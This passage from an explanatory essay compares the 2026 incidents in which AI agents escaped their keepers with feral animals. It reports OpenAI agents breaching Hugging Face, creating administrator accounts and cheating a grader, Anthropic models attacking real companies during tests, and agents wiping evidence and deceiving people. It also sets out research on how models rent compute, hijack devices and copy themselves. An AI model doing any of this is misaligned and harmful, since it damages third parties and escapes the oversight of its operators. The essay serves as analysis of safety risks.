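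| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to the connection, and it tells Hugging Face and stops the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in within days, and OpenAI's (2026) announcement of 21 July credited it with stopping the activity on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI learned that its agents were involved nine days after the break-in began, about eight weeks after one of its teams first saw an agent online without permission. On 17 July, OpenAI was like a man who phones his neighbour to ask whether the dogs loose in the neighbour's field have hurt any of the sheep he keeps there, not knowing that the dogs are his own.

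Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI missing some signals and failing to act on others. The alert of 27 June looks like the growl that puts a dog's owner on notice. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't understand the significance of the message board. That would be a weak defence under the English rule for dogs, because the knowledge of an employee in charge of the animal is enough, and the staff on call in June had traced the activity to the tests. OpenAI could still argue that the agents had damaged only its own systems at that point, which was a poor guide to what they would do to somebody else's.

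### Open gates

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs and had found three break-ins by the next day. Anthropic had been running Claude, its family of models, on exercises built by the testing company Irregular. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but the connection was open because the two companies had misunderstood each other.

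In the first case, the model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and obtained several hundred rows of its data. In the second, a model called Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 computers belonging to strangers. In the third, a research model searched about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

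According to a correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, the models got into those systems without having to break out, and by Anthropic's account they did not "escape". LobsterBlog, a newsletter, reports that Irregular's exercises also let a Meta model and an OpenAI model reach real websites, and that Irregular described Meta's case to Reuters as the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's.

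The earliest of the three cases dated from April, so about three months passed before anybody noticed. Anthropic contacted the organisations concerned on 27 July, and the two it reached had noticed nothing. In August it found a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

For the most part nobody stopped these agents. The public repository's own security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour. The research model stopped by itself, but when Anthropic ran it again from earlier points in the same transcript, it usually kept attacking. Anthropic and OpenAI had in effect shut their animals in a yard with no way back to the kennel. In the January case the model broke into other people's systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task, and OpenAI lists the lack of a safe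 way to give up among the causes of its agents' behaviour.

An open gate doesn't explain everything, because some models are much more likely than others to do harm once they are through it. Fortune (2026) quotes a commentator who said that Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". This is partly right, since the instructions told the models to attack and never said which computers were off limits. In July Anthropic thought the cases were closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by its models. It later withdrew that reading, and now says that the models were reckless and discounted strong evidence that they were on the real internet. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a rebuilt version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did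 something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models.

In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported trouble with agents it was running. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes how agents built on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted against real people and organisations, and in one case tried to trick people into adding malware to free software. Agents also created fake profiles and wiped evidence of what they had done, according to Fortune. The UK institute operated the agents and the companies only developed the models, so a victim might have been able to treat either as the keeper. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a policy research group, places a Claude agent's part in these tests at Level 2 of its scale for loss of control. IST's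 *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) gives the same grade to two other cases in which models went past their limits and acted on real systems without specific authorisation.

### Known to whom

All these agents had keepers, and everybody now knows who they were. The victims didn't know at the time.

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had a log of more than 17,000 actions and had reported the matter to the police, but it couldn't tell which model had powered the agents. As far as it knew, they might have been strays or a criminal's trained attack dogs. Hugging Face and OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI found that its agents held credentials Hugging Face had already identified as stolen. Hugging Face's records also contained the name of one of OpenAI's servers, which worked much like the tattoo in McKenzie Duncan's ear.

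Anthropic's victims had even less information, and two of them learned of the incidents only because Anthropic told them. We can call these escapes from known keepers mainly because the keepers checked their records and admitted responsibility. Anthropic could do that because it had kept transcripts of every run it needed to check. Hugging Face would probably have traced OpenAI eventually, but it is hard to see how Anthropic's victims would have traced Anthropic.

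A private person's agent may leave no such trail. Mint's *A user's guide to the universe of rogue AI bots* describes an agent that, in February, wrote a derogatory post about a software developer who had refused its contribution to his code. A developer in that position can see an account name and what the agent has written, but not whether its operator approved the post, hasn't looked at the agent for weeks, or is dead. If the operator is alive and finds out, he can keep quiet, and he may not have a public reputation that silence could damage, as a company does.

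### Who accepted responsibility

OpenAI acknowledged that its models had done it, and published its findings. The help it announced for Hugging Face was in kind: it joined the investigation, contributed to Hugging Face's own review and gave the company access to models reserved for trusted defenders. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists. Under the old rule for trespassing livestock, it would first have billed OpenAI for the damage.

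Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", an attitude it attributes to a culture of reviewing failures without assigning blame. This is generous towards Irregular, but it concerns repairs to the testing process and does not commit Anthropic to paying for the damage. Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, which will initially run for eight weeks.

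*The Rise of Rogue AI Agents*, by Simonnet, who works for a security company, reports that nobody had sued or taken enforcement action by the middle of August. A victim who sued OpenAI might not need a special rule for animals or agents. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, who called the security of the sandboxes "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who sits on an advisory council at OpenAI, described the hack as negligence. If a court agreed, Hugging Face would have an ordinary negligence claim for at least some of its losses. Strict liability would matter more in a case like Anthropic's, where the company could say it had relied on a specialist to build a closed environment.

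Disclosure has become more regular since then. The Indian Express reports that in September OpenAI described six more instances of unexpected or worrying behaviour and announced a system for publishing such cases. This makes it easier to identify an agent's keeper, at least for agents kept by OpenAI.

### Whether any of them was feral

None of these agents is known to have lived or bred without human care. As far as anyone has shown, the model behind the Hugging Face attack stayed on OpenAI's machines and acted on other people's computers from there, like a dog that bites somebody two streets away without leaving its kennel. OpenAI didn't need to catch anything. It ended the tests once it understood what was happening, and by 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with that family of models and had locked away the weights. Six days later it found one more version and shut that down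 too. It also had to clean up after the agents, which had created 22 administrator accounts for themselves.

The agents also did not sustain their own numbers. OpenAI started all of them, and the message board grew as the company launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. The number of messages peaked on 11 July and had fallen sharply by the end of 13 July, after many agents' runs had ended. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many ended at once. Similarly, ICAM says that roaming dogs seldom maintain their numbers unless people keep adding to them.

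The newsletter post *…but have the weights left the server?* points out that OpenAI overlooked the escape for days, and asks the company to show that no copy of the model is running on somebody else's computer, though it concedes that this seems unlikely. The request is reasonable, because models have copied themselves in laboratory tests. Anthropic has stated that Claude did not exfiltrate itself in any of the company's first three cases.

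The best outside evidence about OpenAI's agents is the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work for METR and one for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had about 1,300 agents' transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, most of which they had to analyse with AI. They think most of the activity on the board in the days before the attack was aimed at fooling the marking program. A model trying to cheat in a test has no obvious reason to establish itself elsewhere. But their investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the last week, including 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

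Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology, described to the Associated Press how an agent could really lose its keeper. It would arrange to run on hardware outside its developer's control, either paying for it or hiding from whoever did, so nobody could switch it off. An agent hiding on somebody else's account would be living like a city rat. No such case had turned up by the end of November, when Miner (2026) sorted the year's headlines into four groups in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*. The groups cover the Hugging Face attack, the Anthropic cases, a coding tool called Cursor, and a controlled study. None covers agents that nobody was running.

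Agents at OpenAI did leave work that later agents used. The agent that founded the July message board passed its research on to a later agent with the same exercise, which became the main organiser and assigned work to hundreds of others. On 19 July, agents built on a different model found files that earlier agents had left and used them to regain control of the shared service. Rana and Singh would count this as memory passing to later versions. It is more like foxes moving into a den that other foxes dug than like foxes having cubs, because the files helped whichever agents OpenAI started next but didn't produce more agents.

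The habits came from training. OpenAI found that agents sent each other unauthorised messages more and more often during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack. Elaborate cheating also became more common, and the training then reinforced it. OpenAI had not wanted a model that cheated, but it produced one by rewarding agents that got results, much as a farmer who breeds only his best hunting dogs may end up with dogs that kill chickens.

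## What living without keepers does to a domestic population

The agents that attacked Hugging Face learned their habits in training, while OpenAI was still running them. No agents are known to have run for long without an operator, so the evidence on the effects of living without keepers comes from animals.

Suppose somebody leaves a tame cat at an empty farm. A year later it runs from people. Twenty years later there are still thin, shy cats in the barns, and a visitor would call all of them feral. There are three possible explanations, and more than one may be true:

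- **Lost habituation.** Each cat is shy because of its own life. The abandoned cat stopped trusting people, and the kittens born in the barn never learned to.
- **Adaptation.** Bold cats died younger or raised fewer kittens, so over the generations the colony inherited a different temperament.
- **Fresh abandonment.** Most of the kittens die, and there are still cats in the barns only because people keep leaving more of them there.

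Strictly speaking, feralization is a domestic population's adaptation to living without keepers. If kittens taken early from a shy cat colony grew up as ordinary pets, inheritance would be a poor explanation of the colony's shyness. If the colony died out after people stopped abandoning cats there, it had depended on new arrivals. Biologists usually have less evidence than this. Feral roosters and guppies, for example, are more fearful and more alert to predators than domestic ones, but Gering and colleagues note that nobody has systematically worked out how much of such differences comes from learning and how much from genes.

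### Why it isn't domestication in reverse

Many early naturalists thought that domestic animals and plants always returned to their ancestors' form once they escaped. Darwin doubted it, and the evidence that Gering and colleagues review supports him. Even when an ancestral trait returns, the genes behind it may be new.

Rice is the clearest case. Wild rice drops its seeds when they ripen, and farmers bred rice that holds them until harvest. Some farmed rice has since turned into a weed that drops its seeds again. In the United States, weedy rice still has the domestic version of a key gene for holding seeds, but changes elsewhere in the genome make the seeds fall. Those changes are in different places in the two main groups of American weeds. In Southeast Asia, weedy rice regained the wild version of the gene at least partly by crossing with wild rice.

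Other effects of domestication persist. Domestic animals tend to have smaller brains than their wild relatives, and most studies find that feral populations have not regained the lost size. The dingo is an exception, perhaps because it has lived wild for thousands of years. In the descendants of pigs that people released on the Galápagos Islands about a century ago, the relative sizes of different brain regions have changed. Feral chickens still carry gut bacteria with some resistance to farm antibiotics, many generations after their ancestors left the farm.

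Many of these comparisons use a domestic breed that isn't descended from the same stock as the feral animals, so some of the differences may have existed before the escape.

### Looking for selection in the genome

Geneticists check whether a population has adapted by looking for selective sweeps. Animals inherit DNA in long stretches. If one hen has a variant that helps her raise more chicks, her descendants inherit the variant together with the DNA beside it. When nearly every bird has the variant, nearly every bird also has the same DNA on either side of it. The birds still differ elsewhere, so the sweep shows up as an unusually uniform stretch.

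Chance can also produce uniform stretches of DNA. If a flock descends from five birds, all its members will share some variants just because those five birds had them. Biologists call this random change genetic drift, and it is strongest in small populations.

**Chickens.** Johnsson, Gering and colleagues (2016), in *Feralisation targets different genomic loci to domestication in the chicken*, studied the chickens that roam the Hawaiian island of Kauai. Storms in the late twentieth century freed domestic chickens, which bred with a small population already living on the island. The earlier birds probably descended from red junglefowl, the chicken's wild ancestor, which had been there since about 1200.

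The researchers sequenced the DNA of 23 birds and found 37 stretches that looked like selective sweeps. About two-thirds of them did not overlap the stretches where farm chickens show signs of selection. A second method found 62 candidates, of which only 8 overlapped. If feralization had reversed domestication, the overlap should have been much larger. Some of the Kauai birds still carried two mutations that almost all modern domestic breeds share, so life in the wild had not eliminated them.

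To find out what the genes in these stretches do, the researchers used a laboratory population bred from junglefowl and laying hens. Several of the genes were linked to the number of eggs a hen laid or to the size of the comb. Chickens prefer mates with large combs. One gene was linked to brooding, when a hen stops laying and sits on her eggs until they hatch. Breeders have almost eliminated brooding from laying hens, but eggs laid in the wild won't hatch without it.

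Interbreeding between farm chickens and junglefowl makes the result harder to interpret. If nearly all the feral birds on an island have the junglefowl version of a gene, selection may have favoured it after the farm chickens escaped. But the version may also have been universal among the junglefowl long before any farm chickens arrived, in which case the sweep has nothing to do with feralization. Johnsson and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although most of their candidate stretches look more like domestic DNA. They also say that without samples from before the storms they can't be certain that any stretch is a true sweep.

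Newly escaped farm birds cause the opposite problem, because they bring domestic genes back into the population and can hide the adaptation that has taken place. Some kind of mixing is common, and Gering and colleagues think that feral populations descended from a single domestic stock may be the minority. Ancient DNA has shown that Przewalski's horses, once thought to be truly wild, descend from horses that the Botai culture domesticated and have since acquired harmful gene variants from other domestic horses.

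Australia is a better place to look, because it had no wolves and, until Europeans arrived, no other dogs for dingoes to breed with. *Genomic regions under selection in the feralization of the dingoes* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) sequenced ten dingoes and compared them with dogs and wolves from many countries. The dingoes' closest relatives were the singing dogs of New Guinea, which also live wild. Their closest domestic relatives were the village dogs of Indonesia, whose line separated from the dingoes' roughly 8,300 years ago.

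This means that the dingo's ancestors were domestic dogs, which largely answers the question that Ballard and Wilson left open. Dingoes do lack the extra copies of the starch-digesting gene that Ballard and Wilson wanted to look for. But Zhang and colleagues associate those copies with dogs that lived among farmers, so domestic dogs from a people who didn't farm could have lacked them too.

Researchers found 50 genes in regions that selection seems to have favoured in dingoes, many of them involved in digestion and metabolism. In 13 of the 50, dingoes were more like wolves than like dogs. For the four genes that the researchers examined closely, dingoes probably inherited the wolf-like versions rather than evolving them again. The village dogs of southern East Asia still have both the wolf-like versions and the others. The dingo's ancestors probably had both too, and in Australia the wolf-like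 versions replaced the others. One variant in a gene that affects nerve cells, for example, occurs in all the dingoes, 93 per cent of the wolves and about a third of the southern East Asian dogs.

**Cats.** *Impact of feralization on evolutionary trajectories* (Nieto-Blázquez, Gómez-Suárez and colleagues, 2024) examined whether feral cats have adapted, as the chickens and dingoes seem to have. It studied cats on Dirk Hartog Island in Australia and Kaho'olawe in Hawaii, where they have lived for up to about 200 years. Few or no people live on either island, so few new pets arrive. The study identified the parts of the genome where the feral cats differed most from domestic cats and assessed what had probably caused each difference.

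| Probable cause | Dirk Hartog Island | Kaho'olawe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic drift | 81% | 85% |
| Selective sweep in the feral cats | 9% | 2% |
| End of the selection that domestic cats are under | 8% | 12% |

Most of the differences therefore seem to be due to chance in which cats came ashore and which of their kittens survived. The figures are rough because the study included only four cats from each island. It also attributed a difference to drift when neither the feral nor the domestic cats showed the usual traces of selection, so it may have counted some weak selection as drift. The study also emphasizes that almost 30 per cent of the most altered genes on each island help to build the nervous system, but this is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all cat genes does the same.

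### Dogs that depend on new arrivals

Unlike these populations, the feral dogs that Luigi Boitani and his colleagues followed for three years in the mountains of Abruzzo, in central Italy, seem to have needed people to keep adding to their numbers. The researchers counted a dog as feral only if nobody deliberately gave it food or shelter and it consistently avoided people. Boitani and Ciucci (1995), in *Comparative Social Ecology of Feral Dogs and Wolves*, concluded that feral dogs are "not reproductively self-sustaining". Many pups died young, and the packs depended on people indirectly for food and for other dogs that could join them.

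According to *The ecology and behaviour of feral dogs* (Boitani, Francisci and Ciucci, 2016), a 1981 census put the number of free-roaming dogs in Italy at about 800,000, of which roughly a tenth were feral. The rest, about nine for every feral dog, were potential replacements for the feral ones.

Boitani and Ciucci suggested that much of feral dogs' behaviour is "evolutionary inertia", meaning that it is left over from breeding by humans and has not been reshaped by life in the wild. If they are right, a dog and its pups can live in the woods for years without the population adapting to life there.

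Studies of other roaming dogs also show high turnover. *Population dynamics of free-roaming dogs in two European regions* estimated that 93 per cent of the dogs in Pescara, Italy, and Lviv, Ukraine, were still alive and in the area a month later. At that rate, only about 42 per cent would be left after a year. New dogs made up 5 or 6 per cent of the population each month, but the study couldn't distinguish births from abandonments. *Abundance, survival, recruitment and effectiveness of sterilization of free-roaming dogs*, a Brazilian study, attributed the turnover mostly to people abandoning pets. It found that sterilising dogs had no influence on how many survived or how many joined the population, as one would expect if most of the newcomers were born in people's homes.

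High pup mortality alone doesn't prove that a dog population depends on newcomers. Paul, Sen Majumder and colleagues (2016), in *High early life mortality in free-ranging dogs is largely influenced by humans*, followed 95 litters in West Bengal and found that only about 19 per cent of the 364 pups lived long enough to breed. This is about 0.7 of a pup per litter, so a female would have to raise roughly three litters to replace herself and a mate, which she might manage if she lived for several years.

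The claim about Abruzzo also doesn't apply to all dogs. *The unfulfilled potential of dogs in studying behavioural ecology and evolution*, a review of research on free-ranging dogs, disputes some of what Boitani and Ciucci wrote about packs. Genetic tests elsewhere in Italy show that some packs include grown offspring that stayed, so those packs produce some of their own members. In Spain, a pack with three to five adults killed 57 hoofed animals in six months. Dingoes have survived for thousands of years without depending on new dogs from people.

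### Which animals go feral

Gering and colleagues list about twenty kinds of domestic animal that have gone feral, including pigs, cats, goats, horses, rabbits, pigeons and honeybees. They don't rank these animals by how easily they go feral, but the studies suggest why some do so more easily than others.

One factor is how much breeding has reduced the animal's ability to live without people. People kept cats to catch mice, so they had no reason to breed out hunting. Pigs eat almost anything, and the large litters that farmers wanted may also be an advantage in the woods. Wild boar living near farms seem to have become more fertile by acquiring genes from domestic pigs. Goats can live on rough wild plants. A flock of modern laying hens would have trouble lasting beyond its first generation, because hardly any would sit on their eggs. The chickens on Kauai, however, had junglefowl to breed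 with.

How a domestic population fares without keepers depends as much on the place as on the breed. Dogs rarely form lasting populations away from people, but the dogs that reached Australia, which had no wolves, became its top predator. On Dirk Hartog Island, small mammals had little defence against cats, and 10 of the island's 13 native land mammal species have since disappeared, presumably because cats ate them.

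### What could change in an AI agent

A cat that spends five years in a barn will change, but a model doesn't become wary of people by being left alone. Its weights usually stay fixed after training, and copies of them are exact. If a trading program runs unattended on the same weights for five years after its owner dies, its model will not have changed.

The program could still start to behave differently, because an agent is more than its model. Suppose it keeps notes on its trades, and an exchange closes its account after it describes itself as automated. It then writes a note to leave this out in future. The weights haven't changed, but the program now conceals that it is automated. This resembles a cat losing its habituation to people after being chased, but it is easier to undo, because someone with access to the files could restore the original agent by deleting the notes.

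An agent with permission to edit its own instructions, as Shapira and colleagues' agents had, could change in the same way. An agent's behaviour may also get worse without any change to the agent. One that used to ask its owner before any large trade may guess when it no longer gets an answer. A model that learned in training to behave well only when it seemed to be under observation might behave badly as soon as nobody was watching.

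To adapt, the program would also have to start copies whose notes met Lewontin's conditions, meaning that the notes varied, passed to later copies and affected which copies lasted. Concealment could then spread, as lying could among the fake social media accounts. Müller's group and Boudry disagree about how close AI is to this kind of selection, but the group expects it to work much faster in AI than in animals. A copy of an agent can start with its parent's notes, whereas a kitten doesn't inherit what its mother learned about dogs.

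Changes to the weights would probably come later than changes to the notes. Every litter of kittens gets a new mixture of genes whether or not anyone intends it, but a model's weights change only if someone, or some program, collects data and runs further training, which takes far more resources than adding a line to a file.

The animal studies also suggest a mistake to avoid if anyone finds a population of escaped agents. Most of the differences between the cats on the two islands and pet cats arose by chance. Similarly, if three copies of an agent escaped and one happened to carry a note telling it never to trade on Fridays, thousands of its descendants might follow that rule. An investigator who assumed that every odd habit helped the agents survive would waste time looking for the rule's benefit.

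The other mistake is like overlooking interbreeding between feral and kept animals. An unowned agent might query a company's model over the network, or replace its weights whenever a developer published better ones. Its abilities and behavior would then still come from developers. If it became more polite or more deceptive after three years, the cause might be a developer's latest release rather than its life without an owner. An agent that relied on a company's model would also have a weakness like the laying hen's, since none of its copies could manage without the company.

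The colony that depends on fresh abandonment is the easiest of the three to imagine with today's agents, because it needs no copying. Suppose that 100 people a month lose interest in an agent or die, and that each abandoned agent has three months of prepaid computing left. About 300 abandoned agents would be running at any time. None of them would have descendants, so the group couldn't adapt however long it lasted. A cloud company that counted them every month would see a steady number and might wrongly conclude that they were maintaining themselves. If people shut their agents down before leaving them, the number would fall to zero within three months.

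The company could find out which kind of group it had by checking what started each agent. If a new customer account had started every agent, it should remind customers to close accounts they no longer use. If agents had started other agents, it should compare the parents' notes with the copies' notes before the copies diverged.

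## Whether an unowned agent could support itself

Abandoned agents that run on prepaid computing time die out once people stop abandoning more of them. A feral population has to sustain itself, as feral pigs do by finding food, surviving and raising piglets.

For an agent, computing power takes the place of food. The agent survives as long as its machine stays on and nobody regains control of it, and it breeds by starting another copy that keeps running. Unlike food, computing power can't be stored. A pig can eat acorns all autumn and live partly off its fat in January, but an hour of computing left unused on Monday can't be used on Tuesday, so an agent can only save money to buy more later.

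To breed, an agent also needs a copy of its own weights. A sow carries her genes with her, but an agent that queries a company's model over the network doesn't have the weights and would have to break into the company's systems to get them. The agents most likely to breed are therefore those built on models whose developers have published the weights.

### What it costs to stay alive

Renting a machine that can run a model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) costs $1 to $2 an hour, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). If the dead man's trading program ran on such a machine, its rent would be $24 to $48 a day. With $10,000 in its wallet and trades that only broke even, it would last seven to fourteen months.

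An unowned agent would need more money to reproduce than to support itself. Suppose it earned $60 a day and paid $36 a day in rent. It would save $24 a day, so it would take 45 days to save a month's rent for one copy.

An agent would also have to find somebody willing to rent it a machine. In *RepliBench*, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, models were good at navigating cloud providers' websites, renting a suitable machine and sending cryptocurrency. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. But every model failed a simple identity check that asked for a selfie and a matching ID card, so an agent would have had trouble opening an ordinary bank account without human help. Models also struggled to extract model weights protected by realistic defences and to set up copies that would last.

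The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. This standard is lenient, since a model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of its attempts would meet it, and an agent might not get ten tries in practice. A bank, for example, might block an applicant after two bad ID cards. Black, Stickland and colleagues, who introduced the tests, concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

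### Breaking into a machine and copying onto it

A year later Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether an agent could both break into another machine and leave a working model there in a single run. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0 to 33 per cent in seven months.

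These rates leave out the runs in which a model refused. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so it succeeded in only about 15 per cent of all its runs. The higher rate applies to a criminal who can keep rewording the request, while the lower one is a better guide to an agent that nobody is pressing to copy itself. Even the lower rate is an imperfect guide, because the researchers had told the model to copy itself or another model.

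The Claude and GPT models were installing somebody else's model, because the companies that made them keep their weights. This is more like a sailor putting rabbits ashore on an island than rabbits breeding. But a published model with 27 billion parameters installed its own weights in 33 per cent of runs. In one demonstration it made three successive copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes, on machines in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy broke into the next machine without human help.

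The machines were easy targets. The researchers had built each with one simple weakness and no further defences, and they gave the agent its address. On the internet, an agent would have to find servers that it could reach and break into, and that had the expensive chips a model needs. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle.

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also reports experts' view that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a company's network would look suspicious. Air and colleagues reply that companies that work with AI routinely move files of that size, and they cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder. Even if each copy made only one new copy a day, one agent would become about 1,000 in that time. The experts' objection is therefore strongest where someone is watching the traffic closely,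 while elsewhere the shortage of suitable machines would matter more.

### Living on television boxes

Anthropic's October 2026 post *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* describes running a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 linked off-brand Android TV boxes, which are plentiful, badly protected and cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* and Saxton (2026), *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word.

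At that speed, the 15 boxes generate about 34,000 tokens a day, or 25,000 words. A 300-token e-mail would take 13 minutes. An agent this slow could hardly run a help desk, but it could work through a long task that nobody was waiting for, such as setting up another copy of itself.

Anthropic estimated that setting up the same model on new hardware would take 71 to 150 hours (three to six days) at this speed. A smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, would take 28 to 51 hours. Anthropic's summary, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*, was that such a replicator might be slow, "with a doubling time of days".

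That figure depends on how much of the work carries over from one box to the next. If a group of 15 boxes had to repeat the whole job for each of 15 new ones, copying the group would take between six weeks and three months. Some of the work probably carries over. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that when the 9-billion-parameter model left notes for its successors, its success rate at setting itself up rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent.

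The post also reports a test of whether models could spread across eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and is far too big to run on a TV box, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device. No other published model that Anthropic tested finished the task without direction from GLM-5.2. The small models could run on the devices but not spread further on their own, rather like laying hens that can live in a barn but not raise the next generation.

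The models that fit on cheap devices can't reliably copy themselves, which Tom's Hardware considers the study's central limitation. Anthropic extended the past trend in general ability and projected that a model with up to 30 billion parameters could be capable enough to do so by the end of 2026. General ability may be a poor guide to whether a model can copy itself, and even a capable model would be slow on such hardware.

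Saxton ran a 1-billion-parameter model on the small computer that controls his house lights, which has 4 gigabytes of memory. The model wrote about 13 tokens a second, over 30 times as fast as Anthropic's 15 boxes, but it passed only six of eight checks. When he gave it a list of three devices it could control, it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list. A model four times the size might have done better, but his script didn't load it because it would have left too little memory to run the lights. An agent hiding on somebody's device would face the same limit, since an owner whose lights stop working will restart the device or throw it away.

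### Doubts about the step to the internet

Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the paper interesting but detected "vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News (2026). He does not think running a small model on cheap televisions amounts to a security crisis. Anthropic does have a commercial interest here, because it sells access to models whose weights it keeps private and is warning about models that other developers have published. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Chris Canal, who runs a company that evaluates AI models, thinks it more likely that AI companies really do fear one another's recklessness. He would have expected small models to become a serious worry around the summer of 2027, so his timing differs from Anthropic's by months.

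Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech makes the most specific criticisms. He has studied computer worms, programs that spread by copying themselves, since the early 2000s, and he co-wrote a study of Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras and routers that disrupted much of the internet in 2016. He points out that getting into the simulated devices was trivial because Anthropic had left a connection open without a password. Saxton reports that Anthropic treats the result as an upper bound for that reason. However, according to Centrum.cz, security researchers found that some cheap TV boxes do leave the factory with that connection open.

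Bailey also doubts that a real network would copy a whole model onto every device. He expects most devices would run something closer to a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. Anthropic says a replicator would be hard to shut down because it has no central point to switch off. If Bailey is right, defenders could concentrate on the few machines that run the model.

Mirai's creators had to do some work for each new type of chip, and an AI model might do that work itself. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver worries about a worm that can improvise in this way. An agent would not have an advantage in speed, because an ordinary worm can already reach tens of thousands of machines in minutes. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told reporters that AI spreading by itself is possible but not certain.

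There is at least one demonstration of each task an agent would need to do to support itself, but nobody has shown a single agent doing them all against real defences. An agent with money could probably already keep itself running if a host accepted its payments. The small models that would have to survive on strangers' devices cannot yet do so.

### How fast copies could multiply

If a population doubles at regular intervals, its size after *t* days is

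N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

where N₀ is the number at the start and T is the doubling time in days. Suppose ten groups of 15 TV boxes are each running an agent, and the number of groups doubles every five days, which is within Anthropic's range. Sixty days is twelve doublings, so there would be 10 × 4,096, or about 41,000 groups.

Animals take much longer. A herd of ten feral pigs that doubled every year would need 12 years. The street dogs that Paul and colleagues followed in West Bengal would need more than 25 years, even if each pair had a litter every year and no adult ever died, because fewer than one pup per litter lived long enough to breed.

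The formula leaves out deaths. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that such a network would keep growing only if infected devices infected enough others. If every group makes one copy in five days, the number of groups rises only if more than half of the groups, including the copies, survive those five days.

A model split across a group of 15 boxes may stop when one of them goes offline. If owners unplug or reset one box in fifty during any five days, about 74 per cent of groups keep all their boxes, and ten groups become about 1,100 in sixty days. If owners unplug or reset one box in twenty, only 46 per cent of groups stay complete, and the ten groups shrink to four. A group that could replace a missing box would do better, but the replacement would also take time to set up.

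### What would set the ceiling

No population doubles forever. Ecologists call the number of animals that a place can support indefinitely its carrying capacity, and it explains why shooting pigeons in a city that goes on feeding them achieves so little. A population grows almost freely while it is small, slows down as food or nesting places become scarce, and levels off near the ceiling. The standard formula for this is

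N(t) = K ÷ (1 + ((K − N₀) ÷ N₀) × 2^(−t/T))

where K is the carrying capacity.

For agents on hijacked devices, K depends mainly on the number of poorly protected devices that can hold part of a model. Anthropic used Kimwolf as its guide, a criminal network that infected about two million devices at its peak (Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* puts it at more than 1.8 million). At 15 devices per agent, two million devices would support about 133,000 agents.

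| Day | Groups with no limit | Groups with a ceiling of 133,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 640 | 637 |
| 60 | 41,000 | 31,000 |
| 90 | 2.6 million | 127,000 |
| 120 | 168 million | 133,000 |

The maximum number of agents has almost no effect on how many there are in the first month, so an early count would be of very little use for estimating that maximum.

Infections could spread from one device to two million in less than a month if each infected device infected another every 28 hours, with no failures, because that takes only 21 doublings. Tom's Hardware objects that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of an agent's work, even at the smaller model's fastest speed. But the infected devices would share that work, and most of it would be done near the end, when there are many of them.

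Its other objection is stronger. Anthropic put the combined computing power of all 133,000 agents at roughly 40 H100s, a type of chip common in data centres. At the prices Air and colleagues give, renting 40 of them would cost $2,400 to $3,840 a day. Each group of 15 boxes therefore supplies two or three cents' worth of computing a day. An agent that could earn or steal a few thousand dollars a day would do better to rent chips, if it could get past the identity checks. Anthropic's researchers also mention this possibility, giving the example of a model that scams people for computing credits.

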